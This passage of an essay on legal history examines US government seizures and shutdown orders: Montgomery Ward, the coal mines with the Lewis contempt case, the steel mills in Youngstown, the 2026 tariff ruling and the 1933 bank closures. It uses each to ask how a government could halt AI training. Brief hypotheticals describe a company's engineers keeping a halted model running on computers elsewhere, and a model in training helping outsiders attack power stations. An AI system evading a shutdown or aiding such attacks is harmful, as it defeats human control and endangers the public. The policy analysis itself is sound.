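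The government tried to appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which refused because the appeals court had not yet ruled. On June 8 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed Sullivan's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Evans took his definition of production from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage and hours law, which counted goods as produced if workers had "handled, or in any other manner worked on" them. He also reasoned that Congress must have meant "production" to cover more than "manufacture", the word beside it. Judge Sparks dissented and adopted Sullivan's reasoning.

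Sullivan's reading of section 3 is more convincing. Congress defined production broadly in the wage law to protect large numbers of workers, and such a broad definition is less suitable for deciding whose property a president may seize. Evans applied it even to children who collected waste paper, which would leave few businesses outside the Act. But he was writing about a world war, and he relied openly on a rule that courts should read wartime statutes generously. A government defending an AI halt under an old statute could hope for a similarly generous reading if judges believed the danger was comparable. It could not count on one from a judge like Sullivan, who assumed that Congress had restricted citizens no more than its words clearly required.

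The appeals court did not decide whether the president could have acted without the statute, and the Supreme Court never considered either question. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before it filed its response to the company's appeal. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court threw out the Seventh Circuit's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, because there was no longer a live dispute. The administration had won in the Seventh Circuit but could not use that ruling as binding precedent.

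### What the buildings did not give the government

During the first seizure, soldiers could keep Avery out of his office, but he still managed most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government held three Chicago properties, while he kept control of most of the stores and the other mail-order houses. A retailer depends on people who know what to order and how much to pay, and Avery's managers still saw him as their employer.

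In the second seizure the Army held more property and had more time, but it was slow to give the workers what the Board had ordered. While the case was before Sullivan, it did very little about union security for fear of harming the government's position. Sullivan ruled against the seizure but suspended his judgment during the appeal, so the Army kept the stores for more than four months while the only ruling in the case was that it had no right to them. It could not make progress on a labour agreement in that time, and workers grew bitter about the delay. Even after the appeals court ruled in the government's favour, there were disputes over the company's revenue. The sums were significant. According to TIME, the Board's orders would give 2,200 employees in Detroit alone about $500,000 in back pay.

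Ordinary management took a surprising amount of effort. When the unions asked for information about individual wages, which the company had always refused to provide, the Army consulted three federal agencies before handing it over. The National Labor Relations Board said the law did not require disclosure, the Justice Department said disclosure would not change the terms of employment, and the War Labor Board said it was good practice. The seizure did eventually work, in that the Army had put most of the union's demands into effect by October 1945. This took almost ten months, and the War Department had wanted to leave as soon as the war ended.

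Officials who only wanted to halt a data centre would avoid most of this work. They would also benefit more than the Army did if a court left things as they were during an appeal. The Army still had to change how a working business treated its employees, whereas a halted data centre would be complying for as long as it stayed off.

A refusal like Avery's to hand over the books would be a more serious problem in an AI halt. The Army could search Montgomery Ward's offices for paper records and could see which stores were open. Officials halting an AI company would need to know where it kept every copy of its model weights and which rented computers it was using, and its own engineers would be best able to tell them. If those engineers were as loyal to their employer as Avery's managers were to him, they could keep a model running on computers elsewhere while soldiers guarded the company's headquarters.

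## Enforcing a seizure in court: the coal mines, 1943–1947

Montgomery Ward's managers obstructed the government, but many of its workers wanted the seizure to succeed. In the coal mines the miners themselves stopped work, and soldiers could not replace several hundred thousand of them underground. The government took over the mines in 1943 and again in 1946, and both times the miners later walked out while the mines were under federal control. In November 1946 the Truman administration turned to a federal judge, who held the miners' union in contempt for disobeying a court order and fined it $3.5 million.

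### The seizures of 1943

John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, did not accept the wartime no-strike pledge. He told Roosevelt that his members worked under unfair conditions, and 500,000 of them struck in April 1943, according to the National Archives' *You Can’t Dig Coal With Bayonets*. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018) recounts that the union also refused arbitration by the National War Labor Board. On May 1, Roosevelt placed the mines under the Secretary of the Interior.

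More strikes followed. In a mid-year statement, Roosevelt called the union leaders' conduct "intolerable" and insisted on the terms the Board had announced on June 18. By autumn he was more flexible. In his *Letter on Seizure of the Coal Mines*, he asked the Board to consider accepting a guarantee against lower daily pay, and threatened "decisive action" if the miners still refused the Board's proposals. The miners stayed out, and he seized the mines again on November 1.

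This time the government could bargain with the miners. Roosevelt's *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943) authorized the Interior Secretary to contract directly with them for the period of federal operation. *Executive Order 9393* (1943) set the usual 60-day deadline for returning the mines after output recovered. By the end of the year, Time described Lewis's gains as "sizable concessions". The seizures had put the government in the owners' place at the bargaining table, and it conceded more than it had wanted to.

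### A contract with the government

The next seizure began with a dispute more about welfare and safety than pay. In the spring of 1946 the union asked the owners of the soft-coal mines for a fund, worth 7 percent of payrolls, to provide medical care, insurance and help for injured miners. It also wanted safety committees that could order miners out of dangerous places. The owners said the fund would cost $70 million a year and argued that only legislators should create such a scheme. When Truman proposed arbitration, the owners accepted it only for wages and hours, according to Wieck (1947) in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, a documentary study for the Russell Sage Foundation.

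Truman seized the mines on May 21 with Executive Order 9728, which relied on the War Labor Disputes Act. The fighting had been over for nine months, but he declared that coal was still essential to the war effort and to the return to a peacetime economy. He left the managers in place and directed Interior Secretary Julius Krug to run the mines and negotiate with the union.

Krug and Lewis signed an agreement at the White House on May 29, and the strike ended. It gave the miners:

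- another $1.85 a day, and $100 in annual holiday pay;
- a welfare and retirement fund, financed by a payment of 5 cents on every ton of coal;
- a medical fund, financed from existing wage deductions and run by trustees of the union's choosing;
- a federal safety code, which the government could enforce by disciplining or replacing a mine's manager;
- safety committees of union members, whose recommendation to clear an area in immediate danger a manager had to follow.

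The owners were not a party to the agreement, and the next day they complained that it was ruinous. Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's study, compared the federal administrator to a chief personnel manager for an industry the owners otherwise still ran. She thought the prospect of seizure had made both sides less responsible about reaching agreement. The outcome supports her, since the union got several things from the government that the owners had flatly refused.

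### The notice and the restraining order

The new contract was to last "for the period of Government possession", but it carried forward most of the miners' 1945 contract with the owners. Under section 15 of the 1945 contract, either side could call a conference with ten days' notice. Once fifteen days had passed from the start of the conference, either side could end the contract with five days' notice. On October 21, 1946, Lewis claimed this right and demanded talks on wages and hours. Krug's department replied that the new contract had not carried section 15 forward.

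The government's position shifted during the dispute. On October 29, a week before the congressional elections, Attorney General Tom Clark decided that the union was entitled to ask to reopen the contract. Ten days after the elections, he gave Krug a formal opinion that the union could not end the contract. These were different questions, but Wieck notes that the dispute had appeared to embarrass the administration politically before the vote.

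Krug proposed that the miners negotiate with the owners for up to two months while the contract stayed in force. Lewis refused. On November 15 he notified Krug that the contract would end at midnight on November 20, and he sent copies of the notice to the local unions. The miners, by long custom, did not work without a contract, so he did not need to call a strike.

Some senior officials reportedly doubted that they could successfully prosecute Lewis under the War Labor Disputes Act. At a White House meeting on the night of November 16, Truman and his advisers decided to take him to court. Two days later the government asked a federal court in Washington to declare that the union had no power to end the contract, and to issue a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. Judge T. Alan Goldsborough issued the order immediately, without hearing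 from the union. He forbade Lewis and the union to leave the notice in effect, encourage a strike, or obstruct the court's decision of the case.

### The walkout and the fines

Lewis made no public statement and did not withdraw the notice. About 80,000 miners in nine states had walked out by November 19, and most of the country's soft-coal production had stopped by the end of the next day. The government ordered railroads to cut coal-burning passenger services by a quarter. Some cities dimmed their lights, and the Capitol dome went dark. The War Department announced that it was ready to help if the coal administrator asked, but he had not asked. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, said that neither bayonets nor injunctions could produce a single ton of coal.

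On November 21 the government asked Judge Goldsborough to punish Lewis and the union for contempt. They argued that he had no power to issue the order, because Congress had forbidden federal courts to intervene in labour disputes. He rejected that argument on November 29 and tried the case without a jury. The government called eight witnesses and the defence called none. On December 3 Goldsborough found both defendants guilty of criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, and of civil contempt, which compensates the other side or presses the defendant to obey. The next day he fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000.

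Lewis ended the strike on December 7. He told the miners to work on the existing terms until March 31 so that the Supreme Court could consider the case free from "public pressure". The fines may not have been why he stopped. The union had not yet paid them, because the court had suspended the judgments during the appeal, and the union's fine came to less than $9 for each of its 400,000 soft-coal miners, or about five days of the raise they had won in May. Lewis also had other reasons to stop, since Truman was due to speak to the nation by radio on December 8 and the government had already asked the Supreme Court to hear the case at once.

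The lawsuit may even have lengthened the strike. Wieck cites a newspaper columnist's report that Lewis and some of the owners were close to a settlement on December 3, until word came that the president wanted Lewis "slapped down" by a court first. At most, the timing suggests that the fines and the prospect of more added to already strong pressure. Lewis also obeyed only in part. The miners were back at work, but his notice ending the contract stood until March.

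### Why the labour law did not protect the union

On March 6, 1947, the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions by seven to two in *United States v. United Mine Workers*. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote the main opinion. In 1943, as Roosevelt's director of economic stabilization, he had been one of the officials resisting Lewis's wage demands.

The union's main defence was the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labour disputes. Five justices held that it did not apply when the government was dealing with its own employees. Vinson began with an old rule that a law written in general terms does not take away the government's existing rights unless Congress clearly says so. He also thought the Act's wording assumed a private employer. It referred to disputes between "persons", a word that does not normally include the government.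 It also allowed an injunction in some cases if public officers were unable or unwilling to protect the employer's property, which makes little sense if the employer is the government. And in the 1932 debates, two of the bill's leading supporters in the House had said or implied that it would not affect the government's dealings with its own workers.

The union answered that the miners did not really work for the government, because the same private managers were in charge and, under federal regulations, the mines' earnings and debts were not the government's. Vinson replied that federal officials could remove any manager and had negotiated the contract without the owners. He also quoted Lewis, who had described his members as "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United States" when he refused to bargain with the owners.

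Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted to uphold the convictions on another ground, thought this reading of the Act was wrong. Congress had passed it largely because of injunctions that Attorneys General had obtained against railroad strikes, so it was odd to find an exception for the government. More recent events were even harder for the majority to explain. In 1943 the Senate had voted down a proposal to let the government seek injunctions to protect the plants it seized. In May 1946 the administration had asked Congress for that power and had not received it. On the majority's view, Frankfurter wrote, "voting down the amendment had the same effect as voting it up". Frankfurter had the stronger argument, at least about what Congress intended in 1943.

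Justice Frank Murphy warned in dissent that, under the ruling, a government could seize any business whose workers were on strike, call the strikers federal employees, obtain an injunction, and return the property to its owners once the strike had collapsed. He thought that was essentially what had happened to the miners.

An AI company resisting a halt could not rely on the Norris–LaGuardia Act, because the case would not be a labour dispute. But the government would still need some legal right for a court to enforce. In 1946 it had a signed contract and a statute under which it had taken possession of the mines.

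### The duty to obey first

Vinson also gave a reason for the criminal convictions that did not depend on the labour law. Even if the Act did forbid the injunction, Goldsborough had to decide whether it did, and he could order everyone to leave things as they were in the meantime. The union received the order two and a half days before the full strike began, but did not ask him to lift it in that time. By deciding for themselves that the order was void, Lewis and the union "acted at their peril".

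This part of the opinion relied on *United States v. Shipp* (1906), in which the Supreme Court had asserted its power to punish a Tennessee sheriff and others over the lynching of a prisoner whose execution it had postponed. Vinson drew from that case and later ones a broad rule that if a court has authority over the parties and the general subject, the parties must obey its order until a court reverses it, even if the law behind the order is unconstitutional. The exception is an order from a judge whose claim to authority is frivolous. Frankfurter agreed, writing that only such an order could be treated like "a letter to a newspaper".

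The rule applies differently to civil contempt. If a higher court later finds that the order was invalid, penalties meant to compensate the other side or force compliance are also cancelled, though a criminal fine for disobeying the order can stand.

Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that obeying an order can destroy the right in dispute. A strike that stops for a few weeks may never restart, so a union that obeys an unlawful order can lose the strike even if it wins its appeal. He also read *Shipp* more narrowly, because the Court had found its own order in that case valid and so had not needed to decide whether to punish people for disobeying an invalid one. Older decisions had let people who defied an order escape punishment if it turned out to be void. Murphy added that Goldsborough had not preserved existing conditions, because he had ordered Lewis to withdraw a notice already given.

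The majority's rule would be very useful to a government that wanted to halt an AI system quickly. A company that thought the order illegal would have to shut the system down first and challenge the order afterward, and Rutledge's objection would apply if the company lost its lead or its customers during the appeal. However, the rule covers only court orders. A company that ignores an official's letter may be breaking a statute, but it is not in contempt unless a judge has also ordered it to comply.

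### Dividing the fine

Goldsborough had not said how much of the $3.5 million was punishment and how much was meant to make the union obey. The Supreme Court separated the two and told judges to base a punishment on how deliberate the defiance was, how much harm it did, and what would end it and deter others. They should base a penalty meant to compel obedience on the harm that continued defiance threatened and the amount likely to work. In either case they must consider what the defendant can afford.

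On that basis the Court upheld Lewis's $10,000 fine as punishment and reduced the union's unconditional fine to $700,000. The union would owe the other $2.8 million only if it failed to comply within five days of receiving the Court's formal mandate. To comply, it had to withdraw the notice of November 15 unconditionally and tell its members it had done so. The Court issued the mandate early, on March 17, and Lewis withdrew the notice two days later. The withdrawal is clearer evidence than the end of the strike that a fine changed his behaviour, although by then he was giving up much less.

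Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have made all the fines conditional. They thought courts should use no more of the contempt power than necessary, and that many lawyers would have told Lewis he was within his rights. Rutledge pointed out that the War Labor Disputes Act limited the penalty for interfering with a seized mine to a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. The union's unconditional fine was 140 times that maximum fine. Rutledge could find no larger criminal fine that a court had upheld.

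When the Court ruled, no judge had yet decided whether Lewis was right about the contract. The union had been fined for disobeying an order meant to keep that question open.

### The mines that the government closed

On March 25, 1947, an explosion killed 111 miners at a federally controlled mine in Centralia, Illinois. Lewis accused Krug of criminal negligence for failing to enforce the safety code. According to Wieck, federal inspectors had made 1,723 inspections since the previous July, recorded 46,521 violations, and found only two mines that fully complied. The union called a six-day memorial stoppage, which its contract allowed.

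During the stoppage, Krug indefinitely closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 people. He chose them for specific dangers, such as poor ventilation or open lights in mines that contained gas. A closed mine could reopen if its manager and the local safety committee jointly certified it, or if a federal inspector reexamined it and the government then gave permission. The other 2,013 mines under federal control could resume work after their managers reviewed conditions and certified them in writing.

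This halt order came during a seizure and depended on it. The Bureau of Mines had no legal power to enforce its inspectors' recommendations in private mines. Krug could close mines because the government was running them, but he could only ask state governors to act on 162 dangerous mines outside its possession. Similarly, a government without a statute allowing it to stop a dangerous AI system might find it easier to take possession of the system first, if it had a lawful way to do so.

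Reopening the mines was awkward. Members of the local committees were reluctant to declare a mine safe from explosions, because the judgment was technically difficult and they would be blamed if they were wrong. Some officials in Washington accused the union of using the procedure to prolong the shutdown, and several states disputed the federal findings. Even so, production was about normal again by mid-April.

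The government's authority to hold the mines ran out on June 30. *Government and labor* (Brinley, 1967) concludes that the union won major concessions on welfare and safety in both its 1946 contract with the government and its 1947 contract with the owners. The miners therefore kept most of what they had struck for, even though the government won its court case. Brinley also blames the conflict for the return of the labor injunction and for the new limits on unions in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947.

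### Lewis avoids the word "strike"

The Taft–Hartley Act let the president seek an injunction without a seizure if a strike endangered national health or safety. Truman soon used it against Lewis. The 1947 contract had set up a pension fund, but its trustees could not agree on how to run it. On March 12, 1948, Lewis wrote to the local unions that the owners had dishonoured the contract, and asked members to "discuss this matter". He did not mention stopping work. Within two weeks, weekly coal production had fallen from 13.3 million tons to 2.1 million.

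On April 3 a judge ordered the union to tell its members to go back to work. Lewis wrote to the miners the same day that any decision to stop work was entirely their own. The union received the order on April 5 and sent the miners nothing further until April 12. That day the trustees adopted a pension plan, and Lewis then telegraphed the miners to return to work. Daily coal shipments rose from 4,419 railroad cars to 23,703 in two days.

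The trial judge fined the union $1.4 million and Lewis $20,000. An appeals court upheld the fines, and Judge Prettyman (1949), in *International Union, United Mine Workers v. United States*, noted that they were exactly twice the amounts the Supreme Court had approved a year earlier. The union's offence was making no attempt to send the miners back when a court told it to, so Prettyman did not need to decide whether Lewis had started the strike. He wrote that nobody would have been in contempt if Lewis had sent similar telegrams on April 5.

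The 1948 case weakens the claim that the earlier fines had taught Lewis to obey. He ignored the order for a week and sent the miners back only when they had their pensions. The 1948 fines came after the strike was over, and the government dropped the civil contempt charges that might have put pressure on him.

### A leader, a treasury and a visible act

Contempt was still more effective against the union than possession of the mines had been, largely because the miners followed Lewis and the union had a treasury. A judge could direct one order at Lewis instead of trying to punish 400,000 people, and Lewis could have obeyed it by sending a single letter or telegram. The court could also impose a painful fine on the union without jailing a popular leader and perhaps prolonging the strike.

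Nobody could hide a coal strike. The Bureau of Mines counted production daily, and in 1948 those figures helped convict Lewis even though he had carefully avoided calling for a stoppage. A court can name a large AI company's executives and fine the company, which has more than enough money to pay. If the company kept selling access to a forbidden model, its customers would know. But a secret training run would leave no public record like the daily coal figures.

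### When a fine needs a jury

Judges today have less freedom than Goldsborough had. In 1989, during a strike at two coal companies, a Virginia judge issued a detailed injunction against the same union, covering matters such as blocked entrances, thrown objects, and the number of pickets at each site. He announced that he would fine the union $100,000 for each future violent violation and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. Without a jury, he found more than 400 violations and imposed over $64 million in fines. The union and the companies then settled, but he refused to cancel about $52 million payable to the state and two counties.

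The US Supreme Court overturned those fines. Justice Blackmun (1994), in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*, explained that they were criminal punishments, so the union had been entitled to a jury trial. Announcing the amount of each fine in advance did not make the fines civil, because criminal laws also warn people of the penalty. The union could not avoid a fine once the judge had imposed it. The judge had in effect written a whole code of conduct and then policed it himself, over several months and across a large part of the state.

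Blackmun distinguished the conditional fine of 1947, which the union could avoid through a few specific acts. Without a jury, judges may still jail a defendant until he performs a court-ordered act, fine him for each day he delays, or make him compensate the other side. A judge could therefore fine an AI company by the day until it switched off a particular model. A court that tried to supervise all of a company's training for years would be closer to the Virginia judge's position, and would probably need a jury to impose large fines for past violations.

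## Seizing without a statute: the steel mills, 1952

Truman seized the coal mines in 1946 under the War Labor Disputes Act, which expired the following year. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he seized most of the country's steel mills without any statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. The decision is the main precedent on what a president may order when Congress has not given him the power. A president who tried to halt AI training on his own authority would be in the same position.

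### Wages, prices and the war

The government was trying to hold down wartime inflation. According to the Truman Library, one agency controlled prices, including the price of steel, and another, the Wage Stabilization Board, limited raises. When the steelworkers' contract ran out at the end of 1951, Truman sent the dispute to the Board, and the union agreed to postpone its strike. In March the Board recommended a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour for 1952 and another 2½ cents in January 1953. The union accepted these terms as a basis for settlement, but the companies refused to settle unless they could charge about $12 a ton more for steel.

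In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, Truman (1952) said the steel companies were making about $19.50 a ton and were legally entitled to raise prices by nearly $3. The Board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton, so they could pay the raise and still make $17 or $18, compared with a little over $11 in the late 1940s. These were one side's figures, but they explain why he would not avoid the strike by granting the larger price increase the companies wanted. He thought that if he broke the price rules for steel, he could not keep them for any other industry.

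The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman said the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defence, and that a shutdown would stop the production of shells and bombs for the troops in Korea.

### The procedures Truman passed over

Under the Taft–Hartley Act, Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry and, after it reported, asked a court to forbid the strike for 80 days. He objected that the mills would stand idle for a week or two while the board worked, and that the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for 99 days. His point about the union was fair, but his point about idle mills was weaker because the Act also covered threatened strikes, so he could have appointed the board before April 9.

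The Defense Production Act then let the government requisition equipment and acquire land and buildings by condemnation, a legal process for compulsory purchase. Government lawyers called the act's seizure provisions "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", which Justice Hugo Black quoted in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Under a third law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president could order military goods from a company and seize its plant if it failed to deliver them. Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's Attorney General during the 1946 coal dispute, noted that the government had not tried to follow that procedure.

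### Executive Order 10340

A few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The order covered 87 companies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340 (1952)*. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and the companies could continue paying dividends. Truman cited the Constitution, the laws and his position as Commander in Chief, but named no statute. He also set no end date. Sawyer was to return each plant once he judged that the government no longer needed to hold it and he had reason to expect it to run effectively.

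Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept whatever it decided. He sent a second message on April 21, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a federal judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court did not rule the seizure unlawful until June 2. The order had therefore kept the furnaces running for nearly eight weeks, much as a suspended judgment had left the Army in Montgomery Ward's stores in 1945.

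### Black's rule

Six of the nine justices voted against Truman. Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Truman's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production. His duty to carry out the laws did not authorize the seizure either, because he had chosen both the policy and the method himself, and the Constitution gives that lawmaking power to Congress. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without authority, Congress had not lost its power.

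The government had also argued that the companies should wait and claim compensation afterwards. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. An AI company seeking an immediate court order to block a halt could say the same about an interrupted training run.

The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* says that only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. The other four justices in the majority relied heavily on what Congress had already decided about strikes.

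### What Congress had rejected

Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, every time with limits. For example, Congress had restricted them to a war or another defined emergency, or set a deadline, usually 60 days, for returning a plant. In 1947, while drafting the Taft–Hartley Act, Congress considered a general power to seize plants in emergencies and decided against it. The House voted down one such amendment by more than three to one. Congress expected a president who wanted to seize an industry to ask for a law for that specific case.

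Frankfurter thought this decision bound Truman as firmly as a written prohibition. He had reasoned similarly about the miners' injunction in 1947, when five of his colleagues disagreed. His argument was especially strong in the steel case because only five years earlier Congress had debated almost exactly the power that Truman used.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has had more lasting influence than Black's. He argued that a president's power depends on the position Congress has taken, and he described three situations:

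- Congress has authorized the action. The president then has all his own power plus whatever Congress can give him, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden. Wilson's seizure of the railroads under the 1916 Act is an example.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. Early in the Civil War, Lincoln seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington without a statute, and Congress confirmed the power many months later.
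- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on powers that Congress cannot take from him. Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had provided three other ways to deal with such a problem and Truman had used none of them.

As Roosevelt's Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of the aircraft plant at Inglewood on constitutional grounds, and the dissenting justices quoted his statement at length. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's press statements as legal authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

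Several justices in the majority did not say that a president always needs a statute. Justice Harold Burton noted that the country was not facing an imminent invasion or attack, and left open what a president could do if it were. Clark believed the Constitution gave the president extensive authority in a grave emergency, as long as Congress had not set a procedure for handling it. Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could order a short, explicitly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. These reservations leave more room for an emergency AI order than Black's opinion does.

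### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had written the main opinion against Lewis in 1947, dissented with two colleagues. He argued that Truman was protecting programmes Congress had already passed, not inventing a policy. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defence and military aid since the Korean War began, and had also passed the price controls. In Vinson's view, a strike would damage the military programme, a large price increase would damage the price controls, and seizing the mills protected both until Congress could decide what to do. He accused the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which the president could only send Congress a recommendation while a disaster unfolded.

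Vinson also gave a long history of presidents acting without waiting for Congress, including Roosevelt's seizures before the 1943 Act and Biddle's 1944 opinion on Montgomery Ward. His most relevant example for AI is from 1909, when private buyers were claiming federal oil land so fast that it would run out within months. Congress had opened the land to them by statute. President Taft, who took a narrow view of the office, nevertheless withdrew it from sale while he sought new legislation, and the Supreme Court upheld him in 1915. Vinson quoted extensively from the government's brief in that case, which was filed by John W. Davis, who was then Solicitor General and in 1952 represented the steel companies.

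Taft's order was a halt rather than a seizure, and it contradicted a statute more directly than Truman's did. But the land belonged to the government, so the case gives little support for ordering private companies to stop using their own computers. Vinson was right that no law expressly banned seizure, but his view that Congress had in no way objected to seizure is hard to reconcile with the 1947 vote.

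### The strike that followed

Truman gave up the mills immediately, and the union went on strike the same day. Truman later took credit for keeping steel production going for more than 150 days before the strike. The union had voluntarily delayed the strike for 99 of those days, and the seizure added about 55.

The strike lasted 52 days. On July 24, Truman (1952) announced in his *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* that six major companies and the union had agreed on the important basic issues. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed a sharp nationwide drop in idleness from strikes that quarter largely to the settlement, which suggests how much work the strike had stopped. The mills were shut for far longer than the week or two that Truman had refused to risk under Taft–Hartley, although an injunction might only have postponed the strike.

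Because the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953, a president today could not use even the slow procedure that Truman had rejected.

### A more generous ruling in 1981

The Court gave more leeway to a president who had some support from Congress. After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to freeze Iranian government assets in the United States (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, 2013). As part of the settlement that ended the crisis, President Reagan suspended Americans' claims against Iran pending in US courts.

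In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that neither the 1977 Act nor an older law on hostages specifically authorized the suspension. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had passed laws on closely related subjects and had long accepted that presidents settled such claims. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, had clerked for Jackson during the steel case.

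The ruling made Jackson's test easier to pass, since Congress could now give its approval indirectly. A president halting AI training could perhaps cite laws on related subjects, such as export controls, but not a long practice of presidents stopping private computing without objection from Congress.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

Under the 1977 Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat may "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" imports, exports and other dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose two sets of tariffs, one aimed at drug trafficking and the other at trade deficits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) reports that the Court found both invalid on February 20, 2026.

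In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The government had conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended entirely on the statute's wording.

Chief Justice John Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Under that doctrine, courts do not read vague laws as granting very large powers, and a president who claims such a power must show "clear congressional authorization". Roberts saw the fact that no president had used the Act for tariffs in about half a century as a sign that it did not grant this power. He made no exception for emergencies, and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan and two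 other justices agreed with the result but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reach it.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. He pointed out that the Court had upheld Reagan's actions in 1981 without requiring clear authorization. Roberts answered that the 1981 decision was "exceedingly narrow".

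Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, so the requirement of clear authority is not settled law there. But the dissenters had joined earlier decisions that used the doctrine against domestic programmes, so a president who relied on a vague statute to stop American companies from training AI at home could face six justices who accept it. That would give him a strong legal incentive to describe the halt as a response to a foreign threat.

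The 1977 Act supports a ban better than a tariff, since "prohibit" is one of its listed powers. However, the Act applies only to property involving a foreign interest, and Roberts described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce. This fits a ban on serving foreign customers much better than a ban on an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas.

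### A presidential order to stop AI training

Suppose a president ordered every company to stop AI training runs above a certain size, and cited only the Constitution. If a statute clearly covered the order, he would be in Jackson's first category. If not, the dispute would be over whether Congress had been silent (the second category) or had refused him the power (the third).

The president's lawyers would argue that Congress had not addressed the question. In 1952 Congress had provided several procedures for a threatened strike, and Truman had ignored the ones that could have stopped the strike or authorized a seizure. If Congress had provided no procedure for a dangerous training run, Clark's view would allow the president to act according to the gravity of the danger. The amendment that Congress debated and defeated in 1947 was about strikes, not AI. A bill that never reaches a vote is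 not equivalent to that defeat, because bills fail for many reasons, including lack of time.

The companies would answer that Congress has made its general attitude clear. It has authorized seizures and shutdowns many times, usually for a particular industry or emergency and with limits. It refused a general seizure power in 1947 and let the requisition power lapse in 1953. In April 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to narrow the president's power to issue priority-rated orders. The companies could also use Black's reasoning, which would damage this order even more than it damaged Truman's. Truman took over a list of named companies, whereas a ban on all training above a set size is a general rule of conduct for an industry, which looks much more like a statute. Letting owners keep their property would not help the president much, since Black objected to presidential lawmaking.

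The companies have the better argument against an open-ended halt. Frankfurter observed that shutdowns in basic industries do not come without warning, so Congress has time to legislate. Congress also has time to legislate on AI risks that people have debated in public for years. But a president could reasonably say that Congress had no time to act if a danger came to light suddenly, for instance if a company found that a model in training was helping outsiders break into power stations.

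Such an order would be safest if it halted training for a short, stated period and expired automatically unless Congress approved it. Frankfurter left undecided whether a president could seize property on those terms. Truman had offered to obey Congress if it overruled him, but his seizure would continue if Congress did nothing.

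## Ordering an industry to stop: banks in 1933, gold mines in 1942

Truman seized the steel mills to keep them running. In March 1933, by contrast, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to stop doing business, and in October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the wartime economy, ordered most gold mines to close. Both industries obeyed without the government taking them over. Most banks reopened within days, and the closure helped end a panic. The gold mines stayed shut for more than two and a half years, and very few of their miners went where the Board wanted them.

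### A panic that spread from state to state

In early 1933 depositors were withdrawing cash faster than many banks could raise it. Francis Awalt was then acting Comptroller of the Currency and supervised the federally chartered national banks. In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969), he recalled that the crisis broke in Detroit on February 13, when Henry Ford refused to help rescue a failing trust company and threatened to withdraw his deposits from another large bank if the trust company closed. Michigan's governor shut the state's banks that night. Awalt had opposed this because he expected the closures to spread, and within three weeks they had. On March 3 alone, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency.

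President Hoover had one day left in office. His advisers thought the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 might let him close the banks, but his Attorney General considered it a weak basis, "a mere shoe string" in Awalt's account. Hoover would use it only if Roosevelt agreed to call Congress into session to pass emergency legislation. Roosevelt refused to commit himself before he took office, so federal officials spent the night asking governors to close the banks in their states. They sent a fire engine to wake the governor of Pennsylvania, who was staying in Washington and had not answered the telephone or the door.

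### Three days on doubtful authority

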